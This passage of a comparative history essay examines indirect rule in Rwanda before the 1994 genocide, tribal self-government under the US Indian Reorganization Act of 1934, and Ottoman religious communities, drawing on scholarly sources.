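In March 1957, nine Hutu intellectuals, including Grégoire Kayibanda, a Catholic journalist who later became president, published the Bahutu Manifesto. They complained that the Tutsi had a monopoly of political power, which had also given them control of education and the economy, and asked Belgium to promote Hutu to public office. King Rudahigwa had said that nothing distinguished a Tutsi from a Hutu, and the Tutsi elite wanted to abolish the labels. The Hutu leaders insisted on keeping the labels in identity papers, because otherwise nobody could measure how many posts each group held.

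Some of Rudahigwa's courtiers answered very differently from the king. According to *From colonisation to independence*, they wrote that the Hutu had been the servants of the Tutsi and that the two groups could not be brothers. A council met in 1958 to discuss the problem but reached no agreement.

Rudahigwa died suddenly in July 1959, and his young half-brother became king as Kigeli V. Political parties formed in the following months. The largest monarchist party, UNAR, demanded immediate independence. Mayersen describes it as a creation of conservative Tutsi, although its nominal leader was a Hutu. Many other Hutu also joined, some out of respect for the old authorities and some because of threats. Kayibanda's party, Parmehutu, wanted to end Tutsi rule before the Belgians left. A moderate Tutsi party that favoured reconciliation attracted few supporters.

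On 1 November, young Tutsi attacked Dominique Mbonyumutwa, one of the few Hutu subchiefs. A false rumour spread that he had died, and bands of Hutu began burning Tutsi houses. From 7 November, the king and Tutsi chiefs retaliated, and their men killed about twenty Hutu party leaders. Several hundred people died in all before Belgian troops restored order.

Colonial papers already affected whose homes were attacked. On 11 November, two armed men near the mission at Runaba asked whether a certain house belonged to a Tutsi. The neighbours insisted that the owner was a Hutu, so the men demanded his tax booklet. It said that he was Tutsi, but someone had crossed out both "Hutu" and "Tutsi" several times. The neighbours argued that this made the entry unclear, and the house survived.

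Belgium now shifted its support from the Tutsi to the Hutu. It put Colonel Guy Logiest in charge of Rwanda, and in early 1960 he replaced about half of the Tutsi chiefs and subchiefs with Hutu. Some of those replaced had fled or been killed, and Logiest dismissed others. Parmehutu won 2,390 of the 3,125 seats in local elections that summer. With Logiest's support, Hutu politicians abolished the monarchy in January 1961, and Rwanda became independent under Kayibanda in July 1962. By the mid-1960s, well over 100,000 Tutsi had fled to neighbouring countries.

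After defending Tutsi rule for thirty years, Belgian officials abandoned it within a few months. They did so because UNAR was hostile to Belgium, many of the younger missionaries sympathised with the Hutu, and the United Nations was pressing for elections that a Hutu party was likely to win. In Robinson's terms, Belgium had lost its old collaborators and found new ones for its last two and a half years. The speed of the change shows how much the chiefs had come to depend on Belgium. Under Rwabugiri a chief had needed the king's favour and a following of his own, but by 1959 a Belgian colonel could dismiss a chief.

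### How old was the divide?

Rwandan politicians have long argued about whether colonial rule created the hostility between Hutu and Tutsi. Defenders of the monarchy said the groups had lived in harmony until Europeans divided them, while Hutu nationalists said the Tutsi had been oppressors for centuries. The dispute is still politically charged. In *Rwanda*, an essay on the governments of 1962 to 1994, Rutazibwa argues that the 1959 revolution rested on a false claim of Tutsi oppression.

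Research by the political scientist Catharine Newbury makes the story of harmony hard to believe. In *Deux lignages au Kinyaga*, Newbury (1974) traced a Tutsi and a Hutu lineage in the southwest, a region that came under the king's direct administration only in the late nineteenth century. Royal rule gave the members of each lineage different roles in a new hierarchy, and the lineages lost their unity. Two lineages are a small sample, but Newbury could see what royal rule changed because it arrived so late. The historian Jan Vansina reached a similar conclusion from the history of the court in *Antecedents to Modern Rwanda* (2004). He found that an older, finer ranking of families was already giving way to a strict division between Tutsi and Hutu in the second half of the nineteenth century. Uburetwa supports both findings, since only Hutu were subject to it even before Europeans governed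 Rwanda.

Mahmood Mamdani argued in *When Victims Become Killers* (2001), a book about the origins of the genocide, that Belgium turned Hutu and Tutsi into racial identities, though he accepted that the kingdom had already made them political ones. Many Europeans believed the "Hamitic hypothesis" that a superior people from Ethiopia or Egypt had brought civilisation to central Africa. Belgian officials and missionaries identified the Tutsi with these supposed invaders and taught the idea in schools.

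Rwanda therefore differed from the pattern in Mamdani's earlier book. Colonial governments elsewhere usually ruled a "tribe" through chiefs they considered native to it, but in Rwanda they ruled the Hutu through men they considered members of a foreign race. Mamdani argues that Hutu nationalists adopted this view of the Tutsi in 1959, but concluded from it that the Tutsi had no right to govern, and perhaps no right to be in Rwanda at all.

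The two accounts can be reconciled. Newbury and Vansina explain why many Hutu already resented Tutsi chiefs when the Belgians arrived, and Mamdani explains how that resentment could become a claim about all Tutsi, including those who had never held power. Some of the revolution's supporters rejected that generalization. In January 1959 one supporter, A. Munyangaju, wrote that 99.9 per cent of Tutsi had no privileges and that Rwanda's problems were social, not racial. Vervust's archives suggest that race shaped Belgian rule less completely than Mamdani implies, since officials often cared more about a man's wealth than his race when they set his taxes and labour. But they kept closely to ethnic lines in chieftaincies and the best schools, which gave people power over others.

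### What colonial rule explains about 1994

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians acting for an extremist Hutu government killed most of the Tutsi in Rwanda, along with Hutu who opposed them. Most estimates of the dead range from half a million to about a million. The Rwandan government puts the figure above a million, which ROAPE argues is more than the number of Tutsi then living in the country.

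Colonial rule helps explain how the killers described and identified their victims. In 1992 the politician Léon Mugesera told a crowd that Tutsi should go back to Ethiopia by river, which repeated the Hamitic hypothesis as a threat. Governments after independence kept ethnicity on identity cards, and men at roadblocks used the cards to choose whom to kill. But *Papers to Ward Off the Threat*, a study of the cards, finds that rumours of false papers were so common that the killers distrusted them and also used other tests. They may have had some reason for this distrust, since the political scientist Timothy Longman, whom Vervust cites, recorded the case of a Tutsi who had moved to a new community long before and received a card that said he was Hutu. When his granddaughter asked him about it during the genocide, he said he had never been rich or powerful and asked why anyone should call him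 Tutsi.

The colonial categories cannot explain the timing of the 1994 genocide. Rwanda had by then been independent for 32 years and had gone through long periods without mass killing. In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front, an army formed largely by the sons of Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. The war, the government's fear of losing power and the assassination of President Juvénal Habyarimana in April 1994 all came before the genocide. Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted killers for *The Order of Genocide* (2006) and found that fear of the advancing rebels and pressure from other Hutu were more common motives than long-standing hatred of Tutsi neighbours. The prisoners may have played down their hatred, but the timing of the genocide also suggests that the war was important.

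Belgium governed Rwanda together with Burundi, which has the same three groups in similar proportions. In Burundi, a Tutsi-led army kept power after independence and in 1972 killed at least 100,000 people, mostly Hutu. Similar colonial categories preceded mass killing in both countries, but which group carried out the killing depended on which one controlled the state.

In *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda* (2021), the economist Leander Heldring compared villages by when the precolonial kingdom had absorbed them. He found about twice as much violence in 1994 in places that had come under its rule a century earlier than others. These places had less violence than others when the government was trying to keep the peace. Heldring concludes that long experience of a strong state had taught people to obey it, whatever it ordered. More Tutsi also lived near the old royal centre, so the comparison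 has to separate the effect of obedience from that of the number of potential victims. It also cannot measure the effect of the identity papers or the removal of Hutu chiefs, because Belgium imposed both throughout the country.

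## Were the American tribal councils of 1934 self-government?

The United States had also conquered peoples with governments of their own, but for half a century before 1934 it tried to break up those governments instead of ruling through them. Its main method was allotment, the division of tribal land into private plots. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, the head of a family usually received 160 acres. The government held the plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it and had to pay state taxes on it. Many owners sold their land or lost it over unpaid taxes. White settlers bought much of the land left after allotment, and Indian landholding fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

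Meanwhile, a federal superintendent ran each reservation. He handed out rations, controlled the tribe's money and had his own police. At Pine Ridge in South Dakota, home of the Oglala Sioux, the Interior Department began by creating a police force, which it reported in 1878, according to *Iron Crow v. Ogallala Sioux Tribe* (U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota, 1955). Some tribes still had councils, but a superintendent could ignore them. This system was much closer to direct rule than anything in northern Nigeria.

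Even critics of the system expected Indians to eventually disappear as separate peoples. In his influential 1928 report, *Problem of Indian Administration*, Meriam wanted special laws for reservations only until their people were "ready to merge into the general population".

### What the Act offered

John Collier, who had campaigned for the land rights of the Pueblo peoples of New Mexico, became Commissioner of Indian Affairs in 1933. His push for a new law led to the U.S. Congress's *Indian Reorganization Act* (1934), or IRA. Section 1 ended allotment on reservations, and Section 5 authorised up to $2 million a year to buy land for Indians. The Act also let tribes organise governments in stages, which the National Archives' *Getting Out the Vote* (2024) describes as a series of separate votes.

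1. The members of a tribe voted on whether the Act should apply to them.
2. If it did, they could draft a constitution under section 16. It took effect once the voters had ratified it and the Secretary of the Interior had approved it.
3. A third of the adults could then ask the Secretary for a charter under section 17. If the voters ratified it, the tribe became a business corporation that could own property, make contracts and sue.

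Tribes did not have to organise, but the Act gave them a reason to. It created a $10 million loan fund, and only chartered corporations could borrow from it. Theodore Haas, the Indian Service's chief lawyer, reviewed the results in the 1940s in *Ten Years of Tribal Government Under The Indian Reorganization Act*. He reported that several tribes that had at first failed to ratify a charter later did so and became eligible for loans.

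### How officials counted people who did not vote

Under Section 18, the Act would not apply where "a majority of the adult Indians" voted against it. Officials took this to mean a majority of everyone entitled to vote, so not voting had the same effect as voting for the Act. At Santa Ysabel, a small reservation in California, 47 people voted against the Act in December 1934 and 14 voted for it, according to Haas's published table of results. But 122 people were entitled to vote, so opponents would have needed 62 votes to keep the Act out.

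Congress changed the rule in June 1935. From then on, the U.S. Code required only a majority of those who voted, provided that at least 30 per cent of those entitled to vote took part. The new rule also applied to constitutions, making them easier to adopt, because they had previously needed the support of a majority of all adults. A boycott still could not keep the Act out, because the Act applied anyway if turnout was below 30 per cent. It also applied to 14 groups that did not vote on whether to exclude themselves.

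Haas counted 258 elections between 1934 and 1936, in which 181 tribes with 129,750 people accepted the Act and 77 tribes with 86,365 people rejected it. The tribes that accepted made up 70 per cent of those voting but only 60 per cent of their combined population. Belloni (2021), in *The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934*, a student project, gives slightly different totals of 174 tribes for and 78 against. Belloni also counts 135 tribal constitutions, whereas Haas counted 93, perhaps because some tribes adopted theirs later.

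About half the people in the tribes that rejected the Act were Navajo. The Navajo voted against it by 7,992 to 7,608. Haas blamed false advice that the government would confiscate their sheep and goats if the Act passed. Their fear was better founded than he allowed, because Collier had already begun to reduce their herds to stop soil erosion, and section 6 of the Act told the Secretary to limit livestock on Indian land. Belloni attributes the vote to anger at those reductions, which continued after the Navajo rejected the Act. The Navajo kept a council that the Interior Department had set up in 1923 to approve oil leases.

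### What Collier borrowed from British Africa

Collier knew about indirect rule and admired it. *Africa View*, a 1986 article by the historian Laurence Hauptman, traces Collier's interest in the British colonial service. The title comes from a book by the biologist Julian Huxley, who toured East Africa in 1929 and came back impressed by British rule through African institutions. Collier read Huxley and saw how a government might work through a people's own organisations instead of destroying them. His ideas also came from a stay at Taos Pueblo in 1920, which had already convinced him that Indian communities had something modern American society had lost.

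The British in Africa usually started by looking for existing rulers. Hailey thought the value of native authorities depended largely on officials finding the "real seat" of authority before granting anyone legal powers. The Indian Reorganization Act was instead based on the assumption that voters could create an authority, whether or not the tribe had ever had one. On many reservations, allotment and decades of rule by superintendents had left little other basis for authority.

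Collier's officials nevertheless sounded like Lugard when they explained how tribes would gain power. Haas wrote that the Secretary would give the councils more power if they "proved capable and faithful to their trust".

### The powers tribes already had

The Interior Department's own chief lawyer, Nathan Margold, took a different view of where tribal power came from. Under Section 16, a constitution would give a tribe certain new powers in addition to those that the tribe or its council already held under "existing law". Margold explained what those existing powers were in his opinion *Powers of Indian Tribes*, issued on 25 October 1934.

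Margold argued that the tribes had been sovereign when the United States first made treaties with them. Conquest had ended their power to deal with foreign countries and put them under the control of Congress. But it had not ended their power to govern themselves, so they kept whatever powers Congress had not expressly taken away. In his view, interference by officials made no legal difference, however long it had lasted. He also pointed out that Congress had written "existing law" instead of "existing laws", and he took the phrase to include court decisions and treaties as well as the few statutes that gave particular tribes specific powers.

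Margold's main authority was *Worcester v. Georgia*, an 1832 case about a white man Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokee with their consent but against state law. The Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. From this and later cases, Margold concluded that a tribe could choose its form of government and decide who belonged to it. It could also regulate marriage, tax its members and outsiders who did business on the reservation, and try all but ten major crimes.

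In Nigeria, by contrast, British law defined a chief as anyone the Governor recognised as one. Margold's argument gave the tribes a claim to their powers that did not depend on the Secretary's favour, and American courts still accept its main point. But under it Congress could still take those powers away. In 1954 Congress voted to end federal recognition of the Menominee of Wisconsin, who had accepted the IRA by 596 votes to 15, and of the Klamath of Oregon, who had rejected it by 408 to 56. Both tribes fought for decades to regain recognition.

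### Inside the Hopi constitution

The Hopi live in about a dozen villages in northern Arizona. Each village traditionally had its own religious and political leader, the *kikmongwi*, and nobody governed all the villages. In 1936 Collier sent the novelist and anthropologist Oliver La Farge to help the Hopi write a constitution.

The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Constitution and By-Laws of the Hopi Tribe* (1937) describes the tribe as "a union of self-governing villages". The constitution created a council of 17 representatives, with more seats for larger villages, and let it decide most matters by majority vote. Each village could choose its representatives in its own way, but the council could recognise them only if the village's kikmongwi certified them. A village could have someone else certify them by adopting its own constitution.

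| Matter | Who decided | Federal control |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland, family disputes and inheritance | Villages | None stated for most decisions |
| Ordinances on public order and courts | Council | Superintendent's approval and Secretary's veto |
| Lawyers | Council | Secretary approved the choice and the fee |
| Fees from businesses | Council | Secretary's approval |
| Range land | Council and federal agencies | Secretary limited livestock |
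| Constitutional amendments | Council, then voters | Secretary called the vote and approved the result |

If the council passed an ordinance on a matter such as disorderly conduct, it had to submit it to the federal superintendent, who had ten days to accept or reject it. If he accepted it, the ordinance took effect at once, but the Secretary could still veto it "for any reason" within 90 days of its passage. If he rejected it, the council could appeal to the Secretary. Under Lugard's system, the Governor also reserved the right to approve an emir's local rules.

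The IRA did not require this veto. It required the Secretary's approval for the constitution itself and for the tribe's lawyers, but not for ordinary tribal laws. If Margold was right that tribes could already make such laws, the constitution restricted a power the Hopi already had. The Navajo later benefited from having no such clause. In *Kerr-McGee v. Navajo Tribe* (1985), the Supreme Court held that they could tax mining companies without the Secretary's approval.

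### Did officials copy the constitutions from a model?

In *The Nations Within* (1984), Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux scholar, and Clifford Lytle argued that most IRA constitutions followed a standard form that the government supplied. The political scientist Elmer Rusco disagreed after studying the legislation and the Indian Office's records. He found that officials had not imposed one model, and that tribes had made real choices about how to organise.

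Felix Cohen, the government lawyer who did most to guide the drafting, left papers that support parts of both arguments. In a 1934 memorandum, which David Wilkins published in 2006 as *On the Drafting of Tribal Constitutions*, Cohen described many possible arrangements and warned against ready-made constitutions. But Wilkins also found that officials had sent a model constitution to some tribes.

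Some of the constitutions share clauses that are very unlikely to have been written independently. The Santee Sioux Tribe of Nebraska based its membership on an official census roll and gave its council one year to correct the roll, subject to approval by the Secretary of the Interior. The Hopi constitution contains almost the same rule, although the two peoples had very different histories. The Minnesota Chippewa Tribe (1936) also needed the Secretary's approval to correct its rolls.

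The parts about how a people governed itself varied more. The Hopi constitution, for example, included the kikmongwi, which no standard form would have done. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Constitution and Bylaws of the Puyallup Tribe of the Puyallup Reservation* (1936) begins with a reference to "privileges and powers offered to us" by the IRA, while the Hopi preamble refers to "preserving the good things of Hopi life". Haas acknowledged that many provisions were substantially the same, especially those that gave tribes the benefits of the Act, but added that the constitutions differed widely on membership, organisation and the extent of the Secretary's supervision. Officials therefore seem to have standardised the relationship with Washington more than the tribes' internal government.

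Even a constitution that a tribe had drafted carefully could introduce a foreign way of making decisions. Many tribes had preferred to talk until nearly everyone agreed, and people who disagreed could stay out of the decision or leave. In a 1986 article quoted in Turtle Talk (2019), Russel Barsh argued that the weakness of older Native governments was "considered and deliberate", because people saw the use of force as a failure of authority. In his view, a republic with majority rule improved on European monarchy but was a step backwards for Native peoples. Barsh generalises about many peoples, some of whom had powerful chiefs, but La Farge had also reported that the Hopi disliked majority votes because these left a dissatisfied minority.

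### How the councils worked in the first decade

Haas was defending his own agency's policy, so his criticisms of it deserve particular attention. He wrote that many officials, including superintendents, had doubted in 1934 that the Act would succeed, and that some did not believe in Indian self-government at all. Some stayed away from council meetings and made plans without consulting the council. He compared their attitude to that of a colonial administrator who feels a duty towards people he considers inferior. Officials also partly ignored a section of the Act that required the government to show tribes its spending plans for them before sending them to Congress.

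The councils could still get things done. The Makah, on the coast of Washington State, bought an abandoned federal construction camp and moved 64 houses from it to their main village. This gave about 250 people better homes and cost the tribe around $60,000. Tribes had a handful of livestock associations before the Act and about 160 by the mid-1940s. Haas also reported that some councillors had favoured relatives or paid themselves excessive travel expenses, but considered these cases exceptional.

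Tribal members could vote their councillors out, and some constitutions also allowed recall. A Nigerian farmer had no comparable power over his emir. But the superintendent answered to Washington, so electing a different council could do little to change his decisions.

### The Hopi council and the coal leases

Hopi voters approved their constitution in October 1936 by 651 votes to 104. Many Hopi did not vote, and critics have argued that they were opposing it in the customary way, by staying away. Some kikmongwis, or village chiefs, then refused to certify representatives to the council. The council could not do business without a majority of its members, and by the early 1940s it had stopped working.

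Supporters revived the Hopi Tribal Council in the 1950s with the help of John Boyden, a lawyer from Salt Lake City. The federal government and mining companies both wanted a body that could sign agreements for the whole tribe. In 1966, with the Interior Department's approval, the council leased land on Black Mesa, which many Hopi considered sacred, to a subsidiary of the Peabody Coal Company for strip mining.

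Traditional Hopi leaders sued in 1971 over the council's decision to lease tribal land. They argued that too few properly certified members had taken part in the decision. They also pointed out that the constitution gave the council power to "prevent" leases but did not mention a power to grant them. The courts never ruled on these arguments. In 1975 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the Hopi Tribe had not joined it and could not be sued without its consent. For legal purposes, the council whose authority the leaders were challenging acted for the tribe.

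The law professor Charles Wilkinson later found evidence in Boyden's papers that Boyden had also worked for Peabody while he represented the Hopi. Federal approval was supposed to protect tribes from bad lawyers and bad leases, but the Interior Department had approved both Boyden and the lease. The council renegotiated the terms in 1987, and coal provided most of its income until the last mine closed in 2019. Many Hopi therefore had some reason to value the council, even if they disliked how the mining began.

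Representation is still disputed. The Hopi Tribe's *Tribal Government* page lists 22 representatives but reports none for Shungopavi, Oraibi, Hotevilla or Lower Moenkopi. In a talk published by the Native Nations Institute, Joan Timeche, who is Hopi, says her people are still struggling with a constitution that runs counter to their village-based system. But by letting village leaders certify representatives, that constitution also gave them an effective way to resist the council, which few subjects of chiefs under British rule had.

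### Pine Ridge before Wounded Knee

The Oglala Sioux of Pine Ridge accepted the Indian Reorganization Act by 1,169 votes to 1,095, out of 4,075 eligible voters. The Secretary of the Interior approved their constitution in January 1936. Older leaders still insisted that the tribe's real relationship with the United States rested on the Treaty of 1868, and many people in the outlying districts saw the elected council as the government's creation.

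In 1955 the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota held instead that the Oglala had governed themselves since "time immemorial", so the tribal court's authority did not come from the federal government. This was Margold's doctrine. It strengthened the council against outsiders but gave Oglala who opposed the council no new way to control it.

Richard Wilson became tribal president in 1972. His opponents accused him of giving jobs to relatives, spending money without the council's approval and using armed supporters to intimidate people. In February 1973 the council held an impeachment hearing while federal marshals guarded government buildings nearby. Several of Wilson's opponents walked out, and the remaining members cleared him.

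On 27 February, local opponents and members of the American Indian Movement, a national protest group, occupied the village of Wounded Knee. They demanded Wilson's removal and a return to the 1868 treaty. Federal forces surrounded them for 71 days, and gunfire killed two of the occupiers. Wilson stayed in office and won again in 1974, in an election that the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found full of irregularities. He lost in 1976.

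In some ways Wilson resembled the colonial chief Mamdani describes. He controlled jobs and armed men on a poor reservation, and the federal government protected him when his people tried to force him out. But he first took office by winning an election, and voters eventually removed him. His opponents wanted federal officials to overrule the tribal government. The officials could say that refusing respected self-government, but they were not neutral, because they had sent the marshals.

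### Did imposed government make reservations poorer?

In *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* (2014), the economist Christian Dippel studied the effects of making separate bands share a government. In the nineteenth century, the United States often forced several self-governing bands onto one reservation. Dippel found that income per person in 2000 was about 30 per cent lower on these reservations than on those whose people had already shared a government.

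Because the government did not choose these bands at random, Dippel used the location of nineteenth-century mining rushes, which gave officials a reason to free up land by putting bands together. Much of the income gap appeared only after the 1980s, when tribal governments were gaining control of more money and federal programmes. This suggests that conflict over the council did more damage once the council had more to distribute. His study mainly measures the effect of making separate bands share a government, so it does not show that an IRA constitution by itself makes a tribe poor.

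In *Indigenous Self-Governance and Development on American Indian Reservations* (2021), Dustin Frye and Dominic Parker compare tribes that accepted the Indian Reorganization Act with those that rejected it, and find that the tribes that rejected it did better economically in the long run. Federal supervision or standardised government may have held back the tribes that accepted the Act. But tribes chose how to vote, so those that rejected it may have already had stronger institutions or more valuable resources. The historian Frederick Hoxie gives a more favourable account in the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs' *The Goals of the Indian Reorganization Act*, crediting the Act with stopping the division of tribal resources and helping tribal institutions to flourish. Both accounts could be true, since a tribe that kept its land under the Act might still have earned more from it with less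 supervision.

### What still needs federal approval

Tribes have gained much more control since the 1970s. The Indian Self-Determination Act of 1975 lets them take over programmes that federal officials used to run, along with the money for them. The Bureau of Indian Affairs now states that tribes have all powers of self-government except those they gave up by treaty, those Congress removed and those federal courts have restricted. The Supreme Court imposed a major restriction in 1978, when it held that tribes generally cannot prosecute non-Indians, even for crimes on a reservation.

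The U.S. Code still requires a tribe adopting a constitution under the Indian Reorganization Act to hold an election called by the Secretary of the Interior and then get the Secretary's approval. Since 1988 the Secretary has had 45 days after the vote to decide, and can refuse only if the text conflicts with federal law. In 2004 Congress added that tribes may also adopt constitutions through their own procedures. Once the Secretary has approved a tribe's leasing rules, the tribe can lease much of its land without approval for each lease, except for mining.

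Many of the remaining controls are in the tribes' own constitutions. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's *Tribal Constitution* requires the Secretary's approval to change the boundaries of the districts that elect its council. The Lower Brule Sioux Tribe's constitution lets the Secretary review its rules on future membership. Some tribes have removed such clauses, but a tribe whose constitution follows the IRA's amendment procedure must ask the Secretary to call an election on the change and then to approve the result.

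## How much self-government did Ottoman religious communities have?

The Ottoman Empire, which a Muslim dynasty ruled from about 1300 to 1922, stretched at its height from central Europe to the Indian Ocean. Around two-thirds of its people were Muslims (Ueno 2025, *Burying the Millet System*). The rest were mostly Christians and Jews, and the sultans governed them partly through their own clergy. Historians named this arrangement the millet system, after the Turkish word for a recognised religious community. Unlike an American tribal council, the Greek Orthodox patriarch in Istanbul had no territory of his own, and many of the Christians under him lived on the same streets as Muslims and Jews.

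By the early nineteenth century, the communities and the state divided the work roughly as follows.

| Matter | The community | The state |
|---|---|---|
| Worship | Clergy ran churches and synagogues | Controlled building and repairs; confirmed and dismissed patriarchs |
| Schools and charity | Paid for and ran its own | Took little part |
| Marriage and inheritance | Church and rabbinical courts | Islamic courts, also open to non-Muslims |
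| Crime | Clergy could impose penances or excommunicate | Judges, police and prisons |
| Taxes | Clergy collected church dues | Set and enforced state taxes |
| Armed force | None | Army and police |

The state's strongest control over the Orthodox Church was the patriarch's appointment. He needed a charter from the sultan, paid for it, and could lose it at any time. In *The Great Church in Captivity* (1968), the historian Steven Runciman counted 61 changes of patriarch between 1595 and 1695. These changes involved only 31 men, because several lost the office and later regained it.

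### The poll tax and lower legal status

Non-Muslim men paid a poll tax, the *cizye*, that Muslims did not have to pay. After a reform in 1691, a poor man owed one gold coin a year, a man of middling means two and a rich man four. The tax was part of an old Islamic arrangement called *dhimma*. *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire* (Braude, 2014) describes this arrangement as a contract between a Muslim ruler and his non-Muslim subjects. These subjects could live under his protection and practise their religion if they accepted a lower status.

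Under the traditional rules, a church had to be lower than a mosque and could not ring bells. Christians could repair old churches but not build new ones, although rulers applied these rules unevenly. Restrictions on testimony probably did more harm in daily life. A Christian merchant generally could not testify against a Muslim in an Islamic court, so he needed Muslim witnesses if a Muslim cheated him. The Berkley Center's *Islamic Roots of the Middle East's Trust Deficit* lists these restrictions among the rules intended to give Muslims an advantage.

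Religious leaders could not protect their people from the state's larger demands either. From the late fourteenth century until the seventeenth, officials drafted Christian boys, mainly from Balkan villages, converted them to Islam and trained them for the army or government. Braude estimates that they took perhaps one boy in forty. Some rose to become grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, and many stayed in touch with their families. The draft continued even though it violated Islamic law and Greek bishops deplored the loss of souls.

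Non-Muslims were still safer under the sultans than religious minorities were in much of Europe. Many of the Jews whom Spain expelled in 1492 settled in Ottoman cities. The study *Minorities* (2012) similarly concludes that non-Muslims were second-class subjects, but that the empire was more tolerant than the Christian states of its time.

### Did one system begin in 1453?

According to the traditional account, Sultan Mehmed II founded the system after he conquered Constantinople, now Istanbul, in 1453. He made the monk Gennadios Scholarios patriarch and gave him authority over all the empire's Orthodox Christians. *The Ecumenical Patriarchate of Constantinople* (Sfondiles, 2019) summarises the powers that older historians believed the patriarch received, including control of church property, discipline of the clergy and sole jurisdiction over marriage, divorce and inheritance. In this account,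 the Armenians and Jews received similar grants, and the system lasted almost unchanged until the empire fell.

Braude disputed this account in a 1982 essay, *Foundation Myths of the Millet System*. He examined how Ottoman officials used the word "millet" and how each community described its founding. Officials rarely used the word for their non-Muslim subjects before the nineteenth century, and no original of Mehmed's supposed grant to the patriarch survives. Braude concluded that there had been no single institution, only "a set of arrangements, largely local, with considerable variation over time and place".

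The traditional story fits the Armenians and Jews especially badly. The Armenians had no patriarchate in Constantinople before the conquest, and their highest churchmen lived outside the empire. Mehmed encouraged a new Armenian centre in his capital, but many Armenians ignored or opposed it. The chief rabbi's authority probably never extended beyond Istanbul, and his office did not survive the arrival of many Iberian Jews in the early sixteenth century.

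Braude also points out that the Ottomans had ruled Christians for almost 150 years before they took Constantinople in 1453. In that period they preferred to deal with local bishops, because the patriarch lived under their enemy, the Byzantine emperor. Once they held the city, they had a reason to support the patriarch instead.

The sociologist Karen Barkey accepts that the arrangements began as separate bargains, but gives more weight to the system that grew out of them. *The Ottoman Millet System* (Barkey and Gavrilis, 2016) describes ad hoc negotiations between the rulers and the heads of the religious communities. The rulers wanted peace and revenue without having to make their subjects alike, while the community heads wanted recognition and support for their authority. These bargains were repeated over generations and became a recognisable way of governing.

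Ueno's research suggests that this took longer than the traditional account implies and owed less to tolerance. Until the late seventeenth century, the government mainly wanted money from the Christian clergy. It then began to worry about Catholic missionaries backed by foreign powers, and strengthened the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs in Istanbul to help them resist conversions. *Cooperation with the Empire* (Ueno 2023) describes how both patriarchs took territory from rival religious authorities and gained new rights from the state during the eighteenth century. The government abolished the separate Serbian and Bulgarian church centres at Peć and Ohrid in 1766 and 1767.

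Non-Muslims may even have helped to spread the word "millet". According to Osaka Metropolitan University's summary of Ueno's latest research (2026), officials used it more for non-Muslims from around 1805, under their influence. The word was coming to mean a modern nation, which gave non-Muslims a reason to claim it.

### Choosing between courts

Christians and Jews could also take their disputes to an Islamic judge, the *kadi*. Mazower (2002), in *The Balkans*, quotes a Christian peasant from Cyprus who sued his son before a kadi over an unpaid debt for a cow: "I want it in accordance with the sharia."

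Christians and Jews had practical reasons to use the kadi's court. The state enforced the kadi's judgments, and the court kept a register that could be useful if a Muslim later disputed the matter. Islamic law also gave some people a better result. Orthodox couples could get a divorce more easily from a kadi than from a bishop. A Jewish woman with brothers normally inherited nothing from her father under rabbinical law, but Islamic law gave daughters a fixed share.

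In the early eighteenth century, non-Muslims in the Black Sea port of Trabzon could take cases about marriage, divorce, alimony and inheritance either to their own community's court or to the kadi, the Islamic judge, according to Çakır's *Some Information on the Practices of Dhimmis* (2022). Historians cannot tell which they used more. Braude notes that far fewer records survive from the Christian and Jewish courts, so the evidence may overstate how often non-Muslims went to the kadi.

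This choice limited the power of the clergy. A bishop who refused a woman a divorce could threaten to excommunicate her if she went to the kadi, but he could not stop the kadi from hearing her case. Historians have found that Christians did not always follow the Orthodox Church's rules on marriage (Kermeli, 2013). Wives in colonial Africa sometimes got around their elders in much the same way.

Kenanoğlu (2011) goes further and denies that non-Muslims had any legal autonomy. In his view, the Ottomans administered them through tax farming, in which a person bought the right to collect a tax. This view fits the early patriarchs' payments to the treasury but goes too far, since church and rabbinical courts did decide family disputes. In a later work, Kenanoğlu and Özekes accept that religious leaders had authority over marriage and divorce, while the state kept most judicial power.

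Non-Muslims had a more valuable choice in business law. *The Economic Ascent of the Middle East's Religious Minorities* (Kuran, 2004) finds that they mostly used Islamic law for business until the late eighteenth century, and that their own courts copied it. Hundreds of thousands then obtained the protection of European states, which brought lower taxes and access to Western commercial law. Muslims did not have this choice. By 1912 they were 81 per cent of the empire's population but only 15 per cent of the 18,063 local traders listed in official yearbooks.

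Kuran regards the choice of law as the main reason for this gap. Christian and Jewish merchants also had better contacts in Europe, and the two advantages are hard to separate because foreign protection often brought both. Either way, a merchant under a European consul's protection depended less on both his patriarch and the sultan.

### The execution of Patriarch Gregory V

A patriarch had to answer for his community's loyalty to the sultan, even when he could not control its members. In March 1821 Greeks rebelled against Ottoman rule, first in what is now Romania and then in southern Greece. Patriarch Gregory V excommunicated the rebels, but the government still held him responsible. On Easter Sunday it deposed him and hanged him from the gate of the patriarchate, and the Church had a new patriarch the same day.

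*Purifying Istanbul* (Ueno, 2025) shows from the Ottoman archives that the government continued to use the clergy. The government gave Orthodox and Armenian Christians ten days to bring their weapons to their patriarchates. Priests joined officials in searching Orthodox houses and registering the men who lived there. The Orthodox patriarch also had to summon each guild and make its members vouch for one another. Sultan Mahmud II found the resulting lists useless because the carpenters, butchers and tavern keepers had not come.

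Late in 1821 the government began to require internal passports for travel to and from Istanbul. After some rebels obtained them, it ruled in 1824 that Christians must first get a certificate of identity from their patriarchate, since parish priests knew them and Muslim judges did not. The clergy cooperated partly to show that they were not rebels, and in doing so gained new power over their communities.

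Smaller groups wanted representatives for the same reason. In 1827 the Latin Catholics, many of them from the Aegean islands, asked for an official to represent them to the government. The government recognised their agent, Natali, and made him guarantee the identity of Latins in Istanbul. Armenian Catholics had no such protection, and the government expelled thousands of them from the city in 1828. It recognised them as a separate community a few years later, and formally recognised a chief rabbi in the 1830s. The security crisis of the 1820s therefore did much to create the orderly set of communities that older historians dated to 1453.

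### Armenian Protestants and Kymlicka's argument

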